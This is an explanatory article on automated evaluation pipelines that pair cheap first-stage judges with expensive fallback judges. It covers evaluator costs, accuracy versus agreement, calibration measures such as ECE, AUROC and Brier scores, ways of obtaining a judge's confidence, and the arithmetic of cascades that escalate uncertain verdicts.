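# Automated evaluation pipelines that choose between cheap and expensive evaluators

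## Evaluators, reference labels and the cost of a judgment

An automated evaluation pipeline scores the outputs of AI models without asking a person about each one. Developers use the scores to compare models, choose the best of several answers before a user sees any, filter training data and reward a model during training. An evaluator is anything that produces such a score, whether a line of code, a neural network or a person. A judge is an evaluator that is a language model or is built on one. The strongest judges can cost hundreds of times as much per verdict as the cheapest, yet the two nearly always agree on easy items. Many pipelines therefore score what they can with a cheap first-stage evaluator and send the rest to a stronger, more expensive fallback evaluator.

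### What an evaluator judges

People were the first evaluators, and their ratings still serve as the standard. Next came automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. You, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* that these metrics are fast and repeatable but need a target answer that someone can write down, which most open-ended requests don't have. A language model can read a rubric, a written statement of what a good answer must do, and apply it to text it has not seen before. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of language models as evaluators.

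Judges usually work in one of two formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Either format can include a reference for the judge to check answers against, such as a worked solution, an answer key or a source document. Judging without any such material is called reference-free.

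The format of a judgment can change its result. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet prefer the second when comparing them side by side. The order of the answers can also change the result. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two very similar answers, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, repeated its verdict in only 65% of cases. The common remedy is to run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the cost.

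A reference helps most when the judge would otherwise have to work out the answer itself. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade two weaker models' answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It did so in 6 trials when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and in 3 when it solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as the reference. Twenty trials on a 2023 model cannot establish an error rate, but they suggest why a reference helps, because the candidate answers misled GPT-4 into misgrading even some problems that it could solve on its own.

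Testing an evaluator requires a second kind of reference, the reference label, which is the verdict that counts as correct for an item. The evaluator is never given this label. It may come from people, an answer key or an executable check, such as a set of tests that a program must pass.

Reference labels contain mistakes that can reverse a ranking of judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared a cheap judge, JEV, with an expensive one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 240 answers from HaluEval, a data set that labels each answer as supported by the evidence or hallucinated. Measured against the supplied labels, JEV made 30 errors and GPT-6 Astra made 32. A member of the team reread every answer on which either judge had disagreed with the label, without seeing the labels or the verdicts. After the labels were corrected, JEV had 10 errors and GPT-6 Astra had 4. Apart from a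 few controls, nobody reread the answers on which both judges agreed with the label, so any wrong labels among those answers remained uncorrected.

### Kinds of evaluator and what they cost

The cheapest evaluator is a fixed rule, such as one that looks for the letter of the right option in a reply to a multiple-choice question. A rule costs almost nothing and always gives the same reply the same verdict, but it can reject a correct answer because of its formatting. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found in *JudgeBench* that automated checkers had marked correct solutions as wrong over small differences in formatting. The team had a language model grade the same solutions and discarded every one on which the model and the checker disagreed.

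The next type of evaluator is the small classifier, a neural network that is far smaller than a chat model and makes one narrow decision, such as whether a document supports a claim or whether two answers mean the same thing.

A reward model turns an answer into a single number. Developers usually make one by training a language model on pairs of answers that people have ranked. They mainly use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chat model to give answers people prefer. To compare two answers, a typical reward model scores each separately, and the one with the higher score is judged better. The two reward models that Li and colleagues tested take no rubric, so users cannot change the standard by writing down a different one.

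Decision-only judges accept written instructions but return only label probabilities, with no text. One example is JEV, a hosted service from the company TypeSafe AI. Li and colleagues reproduce a request in which the evidence is a ledger entry for a delivery of 11 crates, the claim repeats the entry, and the permitted labels are supported, contradicted and unknown. JEV returned a probability of 1.0 for supported and 0 for the other two. The request used 416 input tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. At JEV's price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, the verdict cost less than two thousandths of a cent. Six open models of the same kind came within sampling error of JEV's accuracy on 4,850 public judgments.

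A general language model can do the same job from a prompt. Some models answer immediately, while reasoning models first generate reasoning text, which the user also pays for. Li and colleagues gave every language-model judge the same inputs, asked for a verdict with probabilities and no explanation, and measured each judge's fees and response times on 120 judgments.

| Evaluator | Kind | Fee per 1,000 judgments | Median response time | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
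|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | reward model | no fee (local) | not measured | 94.0% | 71.1% |
| JEV | decision-only | $0.044 | 0.15 s | 92.5% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | answers at once | $0.39 | 0.55 s | 89.1% | 64.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | reasons first | $12.18 | 1.89 s | 92.5% | 93.1% |

RewardBench is a benchmark of answer pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. JudgeBench has 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, each with one objectively right and one objectively wrong answer. RM-Bench varies the writing style of right and wrong answers to test whether polished writing misleads an evaluator.

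The four evaluators score within five points of each other on RewardBench but are 29 points apart on JudgeBench, where the judge often has to work out the verdict. Whether the expensive judge is worth its price therefore depends on the items. A higher price does not always mean higher accuracy, since JEV is both cheaper and more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini on these two benchmarks. Ranking the types of evaluator by price is also only approximate, because GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model, cost between $0.23 and $0.43 per 1,000 judgments, about the same as GPT-4.1 mini.

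GPT-6 Astra costs 277 times as much per judgment as JEV. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which makes its input price 238 times JEV's. Prices for the most expensive models have fallen since those measurements in September 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex, lists the successor model at $8 and $40, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same prices for its model. At equal token counts, a price one-fifth lower than GPT-6 Astra's would still make each judgment more than 200 times as expensive as JEV's.

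At twelve dollars per thousand judgments, costs add up because old verdicts do not carry over. Each new version of a model produces new answers to judge, and each new question set or batch of training data also needs new verdicts. Pairwise comparison raises the cost further, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, so 1,000 questions with each pair judged in both orders require 90,000 judgments. These cost about $1,100 with GPT-6 Astra and $4 with JEV. An eleventh model adds another 20,000 judgments.

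Agentic judges do even more work, running code, inspecting files or searching for documents before they decide, because the text they are given lacks the evidence they need (You et al.). Human evaluation takes the most work. Zheng and colleagues needed 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on answers to 80 questions.

### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is the share of items on which an evaluator's verdict matches the reference label. Agreement is the share on which two evaluators give the same verdict, even if both are wrong. Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen evaluators, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. GPT-4 agreed with the human labellers on 85% of votes, and the labellers agreed with each other on 81%. These figures exclude ties, so random guessing would score 50%. With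 ties included, the figures are 66% and 63%, and random guessing would score 33%.

GPT-4 agreed with its raters about as often as they agreed with one another, but this doesn't show that the raters were right. When labellers who disagreed with GPT-4 read its judgment, they found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. They may have been careless the first time, or a fluent explanation may have swayed them; the vote counts are consistent with both. Tan and colleagues argue that on hard questions people may favour the longer or more plausible answer over the correct one, so JudgeBench takes its labels from answer keys and program tests. It also draws both answers in a pair from the same model, which reduces differences in style and makes it harder for a judge to favour its own writing. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on these pairs when the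 benchmark appeared, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 93.1%.

An invented example separates the measures. Ten questions each have two answers, A and B, and an answer key supplies the reference labels.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label | A | B | A | A | B | B | A | B | A | B |
| Crowd vote | A | B | A | A | B | B | B | A | B | B |
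| Strong judge | A | B | A | A | B | B | A | B | B | A |
| Cheap judge | A | B | A | A | B | B | B | A | B | A |

The cheap judge agrees with the crowd on nine items and with the strong judge on eight, but it is right on only six. The strong judge agrees with the crowd on seven items and is right on eight. A developer who ranks the two judges by agreement with the crowd would therefore pick the cheap one, although the answer key shows that the strong one is more accurate.

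Agreement with a strong judge is also an imprecise guide to accuracy. Here the strong judge errs on items 9 and 10, and the cheap judge disagrees with it only on items 7 and 8, so the cheap judge is wrong on all four. If it had disagreed on items 9 and 10 instead, agreement would still be 80% but accuracy would be 100%, because with only two possible labels, disagreeing with a wrong verdict gives the correct one. For any task with two labels, suppose the strong judge errs on a share *w* of the items, the cheap judge disagrees with it on a share *d*, and both happen on a share *b*. The cheap judge's error rate is then *w* + *d* − 2*b*. Measuring agreement gives *d*, but finding *b* requires reference labels.

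### Three designs and two aims

The practice of chaining language models from cheap to expensive goes back to *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which used the models to answer questions, not to judge answers. In one task, the models read financial headlines and said which way the gold price was moving. The system learned to call GPT-J, a small and cheap model, first. A small classifier then scored the answer between 0 and 1, and the system kept the answer if the score exceeded 0.96. Otherwise it called a second model, J1-L, and kept that answer if its score exceeded 0.37. It called GPT-4 only when both scores were too low. The chain cost a fifth as much as GPT-4 alone and was slightly more accurate, because the cheap models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that FrugalGPT's better-known figure,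 a saving of up to 98%, comes from a different operating point.

FrugalGPT depended on a cheap evaluator that could tell good answers from bad ones. When the models in the chain are themselves judges, the pipeline usually relies on the first judge's confidence, an estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right. In this kind of pipeline, called a cascade, the first judge evaluates every item, and items with uncertain verdicts go to a fallback evaluator. A router instead picks the evaluator for each item before any verdict exists. A pipeline can also run several evaluators on every item and combine their scores, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) does with a panel of diverse models.

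Suppose 30 items in 100 go to the strong judge. A cascade requires 100 cheap verdicts and 30 expensive ones. A router requires 70 cheap and 30 expensive, plus whatever the router costs to run. Combining both judges on every item requires 100 of each. When the cheap verdicts cost next to nothing, a router saves hardly any money over a cascade, and it has to choose a judge without using a first verdict as evidence. However, the items it sends to the strong judge don't wait for a cheap verdict that the pipeline would then discard. A cascade's cost is also hard to fix in advance, because it rises with every low-confidence verdict from the first stage. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) makes this objection to cascades of answering models under strict budgets.

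The kind of accuracy needed depends on how the scores will be used. A developer who filters training data or picks the answer a user will see needs the right verdict on each item, but comparing two models may require only the right average over many items, where errors in opposite directions cancel.

The two aims can favour different judges. The full HaluEval sample that Li and colleagues used has 1,500 questions, each with one correct and one hallucinated answer, so half of the 3,000 answers should pass. GPT-6 Astra accepted 97.1% of the correct answers and 20.4% of the hallucinated ones, while JEV accepted 94.4% and 19.9%. GPT-6 Astra was therefore more accurate, at 88.4% against 87.3%, but its overall pass rate of about 59% was further from 50% than JEV's, which was about 57%. The reread answers suggest that some of the excess comes from faulty labels. A developer can correct such an average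 without changing any verdicts by using a small set of items with reference labels to estimate how often the judge errs in each direction.

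## Confidence: how an evaluator signals that it may be wrong

A first-stage judge saves money only if the pipeline can use the judge's confidence to decide which verdicts to keep. A judge's confidence can help in two ways, but it may help in only one of them.

### Calibration and error ranking

Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches the share of its verdicts that are correct. When a calibrated judge gives a confidence of 0.8, it is right about 80% of the time. Error ranking is the tendency of correct verdicts to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking averages 0.5.

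Suppose two invented judges are each right on 80 items out of 100. The flat judge gives every verdict a confidence of 0.99, so it is overconfident by 19 points. Its AUROC is 0.5 because all its verdicts tie. The two-level judge gives a confidence of 0.7 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong. Its AUROC is 1, even though its confidence is badly calibrated: the verdicts at 0.7 are always right and those at 0.6 are always wrong.

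Suppose a developer has a labelled set, which is a small sample of items with reference labels. The developer uses it to choose a threshold, and the pipeline accepts any verdict whose confidence is at or above that threshold. With the two-level judge, a threshold of 0.65 accepts all 80 correct verdicts and sends all 20 wrong ones to the fallback. This works even though the confidence of 0.7 is wrong. With the flat judge, every threshold accepts either all the verdicts or none of them.

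A developer without labels might adopt a rule such as "accept above 90%", which treats the judge's stated confidence as its probability of being correct. This rule accepts all the flat judge's verdicts, including the 20 errors, and none of the two-level judge's. Good ranking is therefore enough when the threshold is tuned on labels, but a threshold fixed in advance also needs calibration.

The difference also limits what a correction can do. Afrin and Shihab prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) that AUROC stays the same under any correction that preserves the order of the scores. Such a correction could turn the two-level judge's 0.7 and 0.6 into 1 and 0. It could also lower the flat judge's 0.99 to an accurate 0.8, but the pipeline would still have no basis for choosing which verdicts to escalate.

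### Expected calibration error

The most common summary of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an analyst sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) × |*acc_b* − *conf_b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of verdicts in bin *b*, *n* is the total number of verdicts, *acc_b* is the share of correct verdicts in the bin, and *conf_b* is the bin's mean confidence. The next table shows the calculation for 100 invented verdicts.

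| Confidence | Verdicts | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.060 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.10. A developer who accepts the 60 verdicts in the top bin and trusts their mean confidence would expect 3 errors, but there are 9. If verdicts in the same bin count as ties, the AUROC is about 0.65.

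ECE can rank judges in the wrong order for a pipeline that tunes its threshold. The table below adds a third invented judge, which reports a confidence of 0.8 for every verdict and is right 80% of the time. The table also includes the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a judge gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right.

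| Judge, right on 80% of items | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.196 |
| Always 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| 0.7 when right, 0.6 when wrong | 0.36 | 1 | 0.144 |

The judge with the worst expected calibration error (ECE) is the only one whose errors the pipeline can catch. It has the best Brier score because that score measures both calibration and how well confidence ranks correct judgments above wrong ones.

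ECE also depends on how the confidence scores are binned. If 0.6 and 0.7 fall into one wide bin, the two-level judge has a mean confidence of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.80 in that bin, and its ECE drops from 0.36 to 0.12 although no verdict has changed. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) pairs ECE with a measure of how widely the scores spread, because ECE alone does not always show that scores have collapsed onto a few values.

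### Label probabilities

Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the verdict is a single token such as A or B, a developer can rescale the probabilities of those two tokens to sum to 1 and use the larger as the confidence. This step is unnecessary with a decision-only judge such as JEV.

JEV's probabilities rank its errors fairly well. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.875 on RewardBench, 0.827 on HaluEval and 0.745 on JudgeBench, but only 0.498 on free-form answers judged without a reference. Across the three benchmarks combined, JEV was right on 55% of the items where its confidence was below 0.6 and 98% of the items where its confidence was 1. Its probabilities also shift a little with the form of the question, so a threshold tuned for one form may not suit another. When the team asked JEV "is it A?" and "is it B?"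 about the same pair, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.045.

Confidence is harder to measure in ordinary language models. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Anthropic's API returned no token probabilities, and OpenAI's reasoning models did not return them when reasoning was switched on.

Even a visible probability may contain almost no information if the judge writes out its reasoning first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 279 replies from such a judge and found that the probability of the verdict token never fell below 0.99998. The written reasoning has already determined the verdict by the time the judge produces that token.

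Qi and colleagues found the same saturation in GPT-4.1 mini on three public fact-checking benchmarks, where at least 99.4% of the probabilities exceeded 0.999. Their AUROCs were 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51. For three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, AUROC ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, so wrong verdicts tended to have slightly higher probabilities than correct ones. But on rubrics from the researchers' employer, the recruitment company Indeed, GPT-4.1 mini's token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.995. A developer who can see these probabilities should test them on the task before discarding them.

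VERDI takes its signal from the judge's written reasoning. One of its features is the share of reasoning steps whose conclusions agree with the final verdict. A small statistical model, fitted on labelled items, combines this with other features such as the number of hedging words. On the three public benchmarks, VERDI raised GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC to between 0.72 and 0.91 without another call to the judge. However, it can miss errors when the reasoning consistently supports the wrong verdict. On one benchmark, at least four in five reasoning steps supported the wrong verdict in 59% of the errors.

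### Confidence stated in words

The simplest method is to prompt the judge to give its confidence, from 0 to 100, along with its verdict. This works with any model and needs no access to its internals. Stated confidence can also be better calibrated than token probabilities. On 490 answer pairs in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the average gap per bin between confidence and accuracy was 0.12 for the judge's stated probabilities and 0.27 for probabilities computed from its tokens.

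Stated confidence tends to cluster near the top of the scale. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) tested models answering questions, and in one set the median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the items. A cutoff of 50 was useless for 24 of the 33 models because they almost never gave a number below it. With a cutoff between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 of the models passed the paper's validity test. So the difference between 92 and 97 may be informative even when neither number is accurate.

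*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026; first released in August 2025) is the broadest test of this habit in judges. It tested 14 models on JudgeBench, and each model gave a verdict and a confidence score. Expected calibration error was 0.12 for the best-calibrated model, Qwen3-235B, 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.26 for GPT-4.1 and 0.39 for GPT-4o. On pairs where a model's score was roughly above 90 or below 10, GPT-4.1 was right 83% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B was right 54% of the time, little better than guessing.

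That study may overstate the calibration error of the weaker models, because some of its accuracy figures look too low, and lower accuracy at the same stated confidence raises ECE. Mistral-Nemo had an ECE of 0.74 and an accuracy of 20%, on pairs where random guessing would get 50%. The paper does not explain accuracies below 50%, which suggest that something besides poor judgment, such as unreadable replies, counted as an error. GPT-4.1 mini scored 56%, compared with 64% when Li and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark.

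More recent judges do better, but unevenly. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.907, and Li and colleagues found that only 2.0% of its verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated confidence that high in 68% of its errors, compared with 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 12% for JEV. A pipeline that escalated only verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would therefore miss most of Gemini's errors.

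Reasoning seems to improve calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than other models, whether they expressed confidence as a phrase such as "almost certain" or as a number. Asking for only a decimal made calibration worse in both groups.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider set of 2026 models, though on answering questions rather than judging answers. It put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, recall of particular words in books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, with ECEs of 0.069 and 0.086 respectively. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would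 give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

A model's price and release date do not reliably predict its calibration. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that a developer might choose as a first stage, was among the newest models tested but came last, with a Brier score of 0.367 and an ECE of 0.344. GPT-5 Nano, another small model, scored better, at 0.133 and 0.083, but it failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time, and the benchmark counted each failure as a guess at 25% confidence.

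### Agreement among simulated annotators

If a judge's own estimate is unreliable, its consistency may be a better signal. A developer can run the same prompt several times and use the share of runs that agree as the confidence. Tian and colleagues did this with ten runs per pair. ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.07 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 but rose from 0.39 to 0.47 for GPT-4o, which repeated many of its wrong verdicts. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites research in which detectors based on consistency did worse than chance on these self-consistent errors.

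Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, changed the prompt between runs instead. They wanted to know whether a judge's preference would match that of most human annotators, and people often disagree about which answer is better. Their method, simulated annotators, gives the judge five example verdicts from one person, asks it to judge a new pair, and records the probability of each label. It repeats this with examples from four other people. The confidence is the largest average probability:

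*c*(*x*) = max over *y* of (1/*N*) Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, examples from annotator *j*)

Here *x* is the pair, *y* is a possible verdict, *N* is the number of simulated annotators, and the sum runs over *j* from 1 to *N*. Suppose the five prompts assign answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.7. The verdict is A with confidence 0.75, although the third prompt alone would have given 0.95.

The published tests use models that are now old. With GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chat answers with human preferences, ECE fell from 0.217 with the ordinary label probability to 0.095, and AUROC rose from 0.642 to 0.723. Accuracy rose only from 72.4% to 73.4%. The small open model Mistral-7B improved more, with ECE falling from 0.374 to 0.075 and AUROC rising from 0.457 to 0.632. The team later used these confidences in a cascade that guarantees a level of human agreement.

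The method may depend less on annotators' preferences than its name suggests. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' example verdicts with random ones, GPT-4-turbo still reached an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.705 on AlpacaEval. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from averaging over different prompts. The real verdicts mattered more for ranking on a set of summaries, where AUROC was 0.731 for the label probability, 0.734 with random verdicts and 0.755 with real ones.

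The method needs five calls per item, longer prompts and access to label probabilities, so it suits cheap judges best. It is unclear whether consistency is a better signal than the confidence a model states when asked. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the two on 50 difficult science questions answered by GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement across runs correlated slightly better with correctness (0.31 against 0.21), but stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to withhold. With only 50 questions, either difference could be due to chance.

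### Probes that read internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small model that predicts something from these numbers. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a judge's verdict was right, without changing the judge itself. The probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. They use the activations at the last token of the judge's reply and are trained to minimise the Brier score. Activations from a middle layer worked best.

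The training pairs came from PPE, a collection of about 23,000 labelled answer pairs. The team tested the probes on benchmarks not used in training. On JudgeBench, with the open model Qwen 32B as the judge, ECE was 0.107 for stated confidence and 0.059 for the probes. With Llama 70B, the figures were 0.145 and 0.077 respectively. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of a verdict, whereas the agreement methods in the comparison needed ten runs.

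On the easier pairs of RewardBench, the probes made calibration worse. Qwen 32B's ECE rose from 0.027 to 0.106. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probes' caution, since the judges were right so often on RewardBench that their inflated confidence happened to match their accuracy. A judge that always states 0.95 confidence looks well calibrated on a benchmark where it scores 93% and badly calibrated on one where it scores 65%.

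The probes improved calibration but did little to improve ranking. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC was 0.712 against 0.692 for Qwen 32B's stated confidence, and 0.581 against 0.580 for Llama 70B. For GPT-OSS 20B, the probe ranked errors slightly worse, at 0.620 against 0.645. A pipeline that uses confidence as a literal probability would benefit from these probes, but one that tunes its threshold on labels would gain very little. Training a probe requires labelled verdicts, and a new version of the judge may need a new probe. Probes also require access to the judge's activations, which rules out judges available only through a provider's interface.

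### Whether a correction carries to another task

An easier remedy is to keep the same confidence signal and correct its values afterwards. Temperature scaling converts a confidence *s* to log-odds, log(*s* / (1 − *s*)), divides by a constant *T*, and converts the result back to a probability. A *T* above 1 moves confidences towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. The developer picks the *T* that best fits a labelled set.

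The best value of *T* can differ greatly between tasks, even for one judge. Li and colleagues fitted *T* separately for JEV on three benchmarks and got 0.65 on RewardBench, 2.15 on JudgeBench and 4.45 on HaluEval. With these values, a raw confidence of 0.9 would become 0.97, 0.74 and 0.62 respectively. The fits used small samples. When the team applied them to new items from the same benchmarks, the probabilities improved on HaluEval but became worse than the uncorrected ones on the other two.

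In a September 2026 audit, Afrin and Shihab asked judges for the probability that each answer was correct. The audit covered eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and summarisation, with 40 answers in each. They fitted corrections to the judges' probabilities on one task and tested them on another, for 1,176 transfers across 13 judges. The main results cover 448 transfers with eight small open judges, whose uncorrected ECE averaged 0.393. Besides temperature scaling, they also tested Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another.

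| Correction | Source of the labels | Mean change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | all other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 items from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt | 16 items from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

The paper's abstract compares the 34% harm from borrowed Platt scaling with the 9% from temperature scaling on local labels, but the two differ in both method and data. Switching only the method cuts the harm from 34% to 13%, and switching only the labels cuts it to 12%. Borrowed Platt scaling probably does more harm because its added constant absorbs the judge's average accuracy on the old task and carries it to the new one, while temperature scaling has no such constant. Local labels reduce temperature scaling's harm from 13% to 9%,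 a difference well within the audit's margin of error.

Those small judges had so much room for improvement that even a poor correction often helped. With four stronger open judges, Platt scaling from another task made the probabilities worse in 55% of transfers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while the same method fitted on 16 local labels improved it by 0.052 and did no harm in any of the 56 transfers. Each test used only 24 answers, so the individual results are noisy. The audit did not cover pairwise comparisons.

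Checking that a judge is about as accurate on the new task as on the old one does not remove the need for local labels. Measuring accuracy takes labels too, and the check can miss miscalibration entirely. Afrin and Shihab construct a judge that scores half of the answers 0.25 and the other half 0.75. On one task, 25% of the answers in the first group and 75% in the second are correct, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. On another task, these shares are reversed, so every score is off by 0.5, even though half of all answers are correct on both tasks. In the main experiment, the gap in accuracy correlated only weakly (0.25) with the effect of Platt scaling, and the correlation fell to 0.09 with answers from a second model.

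Finally, a correction can disrupt a rule with a fixed threshold. The audit simulated a pipeline that accepted an answer when its score was at least 0.5 and incurred a penalty of 0.5 for each answer it left undecided. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks moved many scores below the threshold, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty per answer rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Where the correction had preserved the order of the scores, lowering the threshold to match would have restored the original decisions.

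## Escalation: sending uncertain verdicts to a stronger evaluator

For each item, a cascade follows these steps:

1. The first-stage evaluator judges the item and returns a verdict with a confidence *q*.
2. If *q* is at or above the threshold *τ*, the pipeline keeps the verdict and stops.
3. If *q* is below *τ*, the fallback evaluator judges the item independently, and its verdict replaces the first one.

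An item also goes to the fallback if the first stage returns an unusable reply. In this basic design, the fallback does not receive the first verdict. Including the verdict would give the fallback more information but would also make the fallback's errors depend on the first stage's.

### The accuracy and cost of a cascade

Suppose the pipeline keeps a share *k* of the first-stage verdicts. On those items the first stage has accuracy *F*, and the fallback would have had accuracy *S*. On the escalated items the fallback has accuracy *E*. The two accuracies to compare are then:

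cascade = *kF* + (1 − *k*)*E*

fallback alone = *kS* + (1 − *k*)*E*

The escalated items contribute the same amount to both, so the difference is

cascade − fallback alone = *k*(*F* − *S*)

Suppose a cascade keeps the first stage's verdicts on 70 of 100 items and sends the other 30 to the fallback. If the first stage is right on 66 of those 70 and the fallback would have been right on 67, the cascade gets one fewer item right than the fallback would alone, because the fallback judges the other 30 either way. A first stage can therefore be much less accurate than the fallback overall without making the cascade less accurate than the fallback, provided its errors fall below the confidence threshold and are escalated. If the first stage is more accurate than the fallback on the items it keeps, the cascade is more accurate than the fallback alone.

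Li and colleagues ran JEV as the first stage of a cascade with GPT-6 Astra as the fallback. In one analysis they pooled 4,850 judgments from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval and set the threshold at 0.9. The cascade kept JEV's verdict on 3,744 items (77%). On those items JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.4%, so the formula gives the cascade a lead over GPT-6 Astra alone of 0.77 × 0.3, or about 0.23 points. The measured lead was 0.21 points (90.2% against 90.0%), which differs from the predicted lead because of rounding. Sampling error could account for a lead that small. On the 1,106 escalated items GPT-6 Astra was right 75.0% of the time and JEV 67.7%, so the cascade was 1.6 points more accurate than JEV alone.

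The cost has two parts as well. If *c* is the first stage's fee per item, *e* the share of items escalated and *m* the fallback's average fee on those items, then

cost per item = *c* + *e* × *m*

Dividing by *M*, the fallback's average fee over all items, gives the cascade's cost as a share of the fallback's: *c*/*M* + *e* × (*m*/*M*). In the pooled analysis, the cascade escalated 23% of the items but cost 33% as much as sending every item to GPT-6 Astra. JEV's own fee accounts for less than one percentage point of the difference. The rest arises because escalated items cost about 1.4 times as much to judge as the average item, which is the factor *m*/*M*.

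Most of that difference comes from JudgeBench, whose questions and answers are longer. GPT-6 Astra cost about $5 per 1,000 judgments on HaluEval, about $9 on RewardBench and, inferring from the pooled average of $7.60, about $24 on JudgeBench. The cascade escalated 65% of the JudgeBench pairs, compared with 25% of the RewardBench pairs and 17% of the HaluEval answers. JudgeBench accounted for nearly half of the cascade's cost with only 7% of the items. Estimates of savings based on the share of items escalated will be too high whenever hard items are also long.

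Using confidence to choose which items to escalate to the fallback gave an accuracy of 90.2%, whereas escalating random items at the same expected cost would have given 89.0%.

### A threshold fixed before the test

In the pooled analysis, the team scored the threshold on the same items they used to examine it, a weakness that the main test of the cascade avoided. Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared JEV with fourteen language models and two reward models on 5,172 judgments. These included the three public benchmarks, 150 replies to multiple-choice questions graded against a trusted answer, and 172 easy control items. Reasoning models mostly ran at low effort, so the results don't show what a fallback could do with more time to reason. On the pooled public judgments, JEV came eighth of the fifteen language-model judges, 1.7 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

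The team set aside 96 pairs, 64 from RewardBench and 32 from JudgeBench, for choosing thresholds. They fixed the selection rule before looking at any results on the other 1,610 pairs. The rule gave a threshold of 0.9 for the cascade from JEV to GPT-6 Astra.

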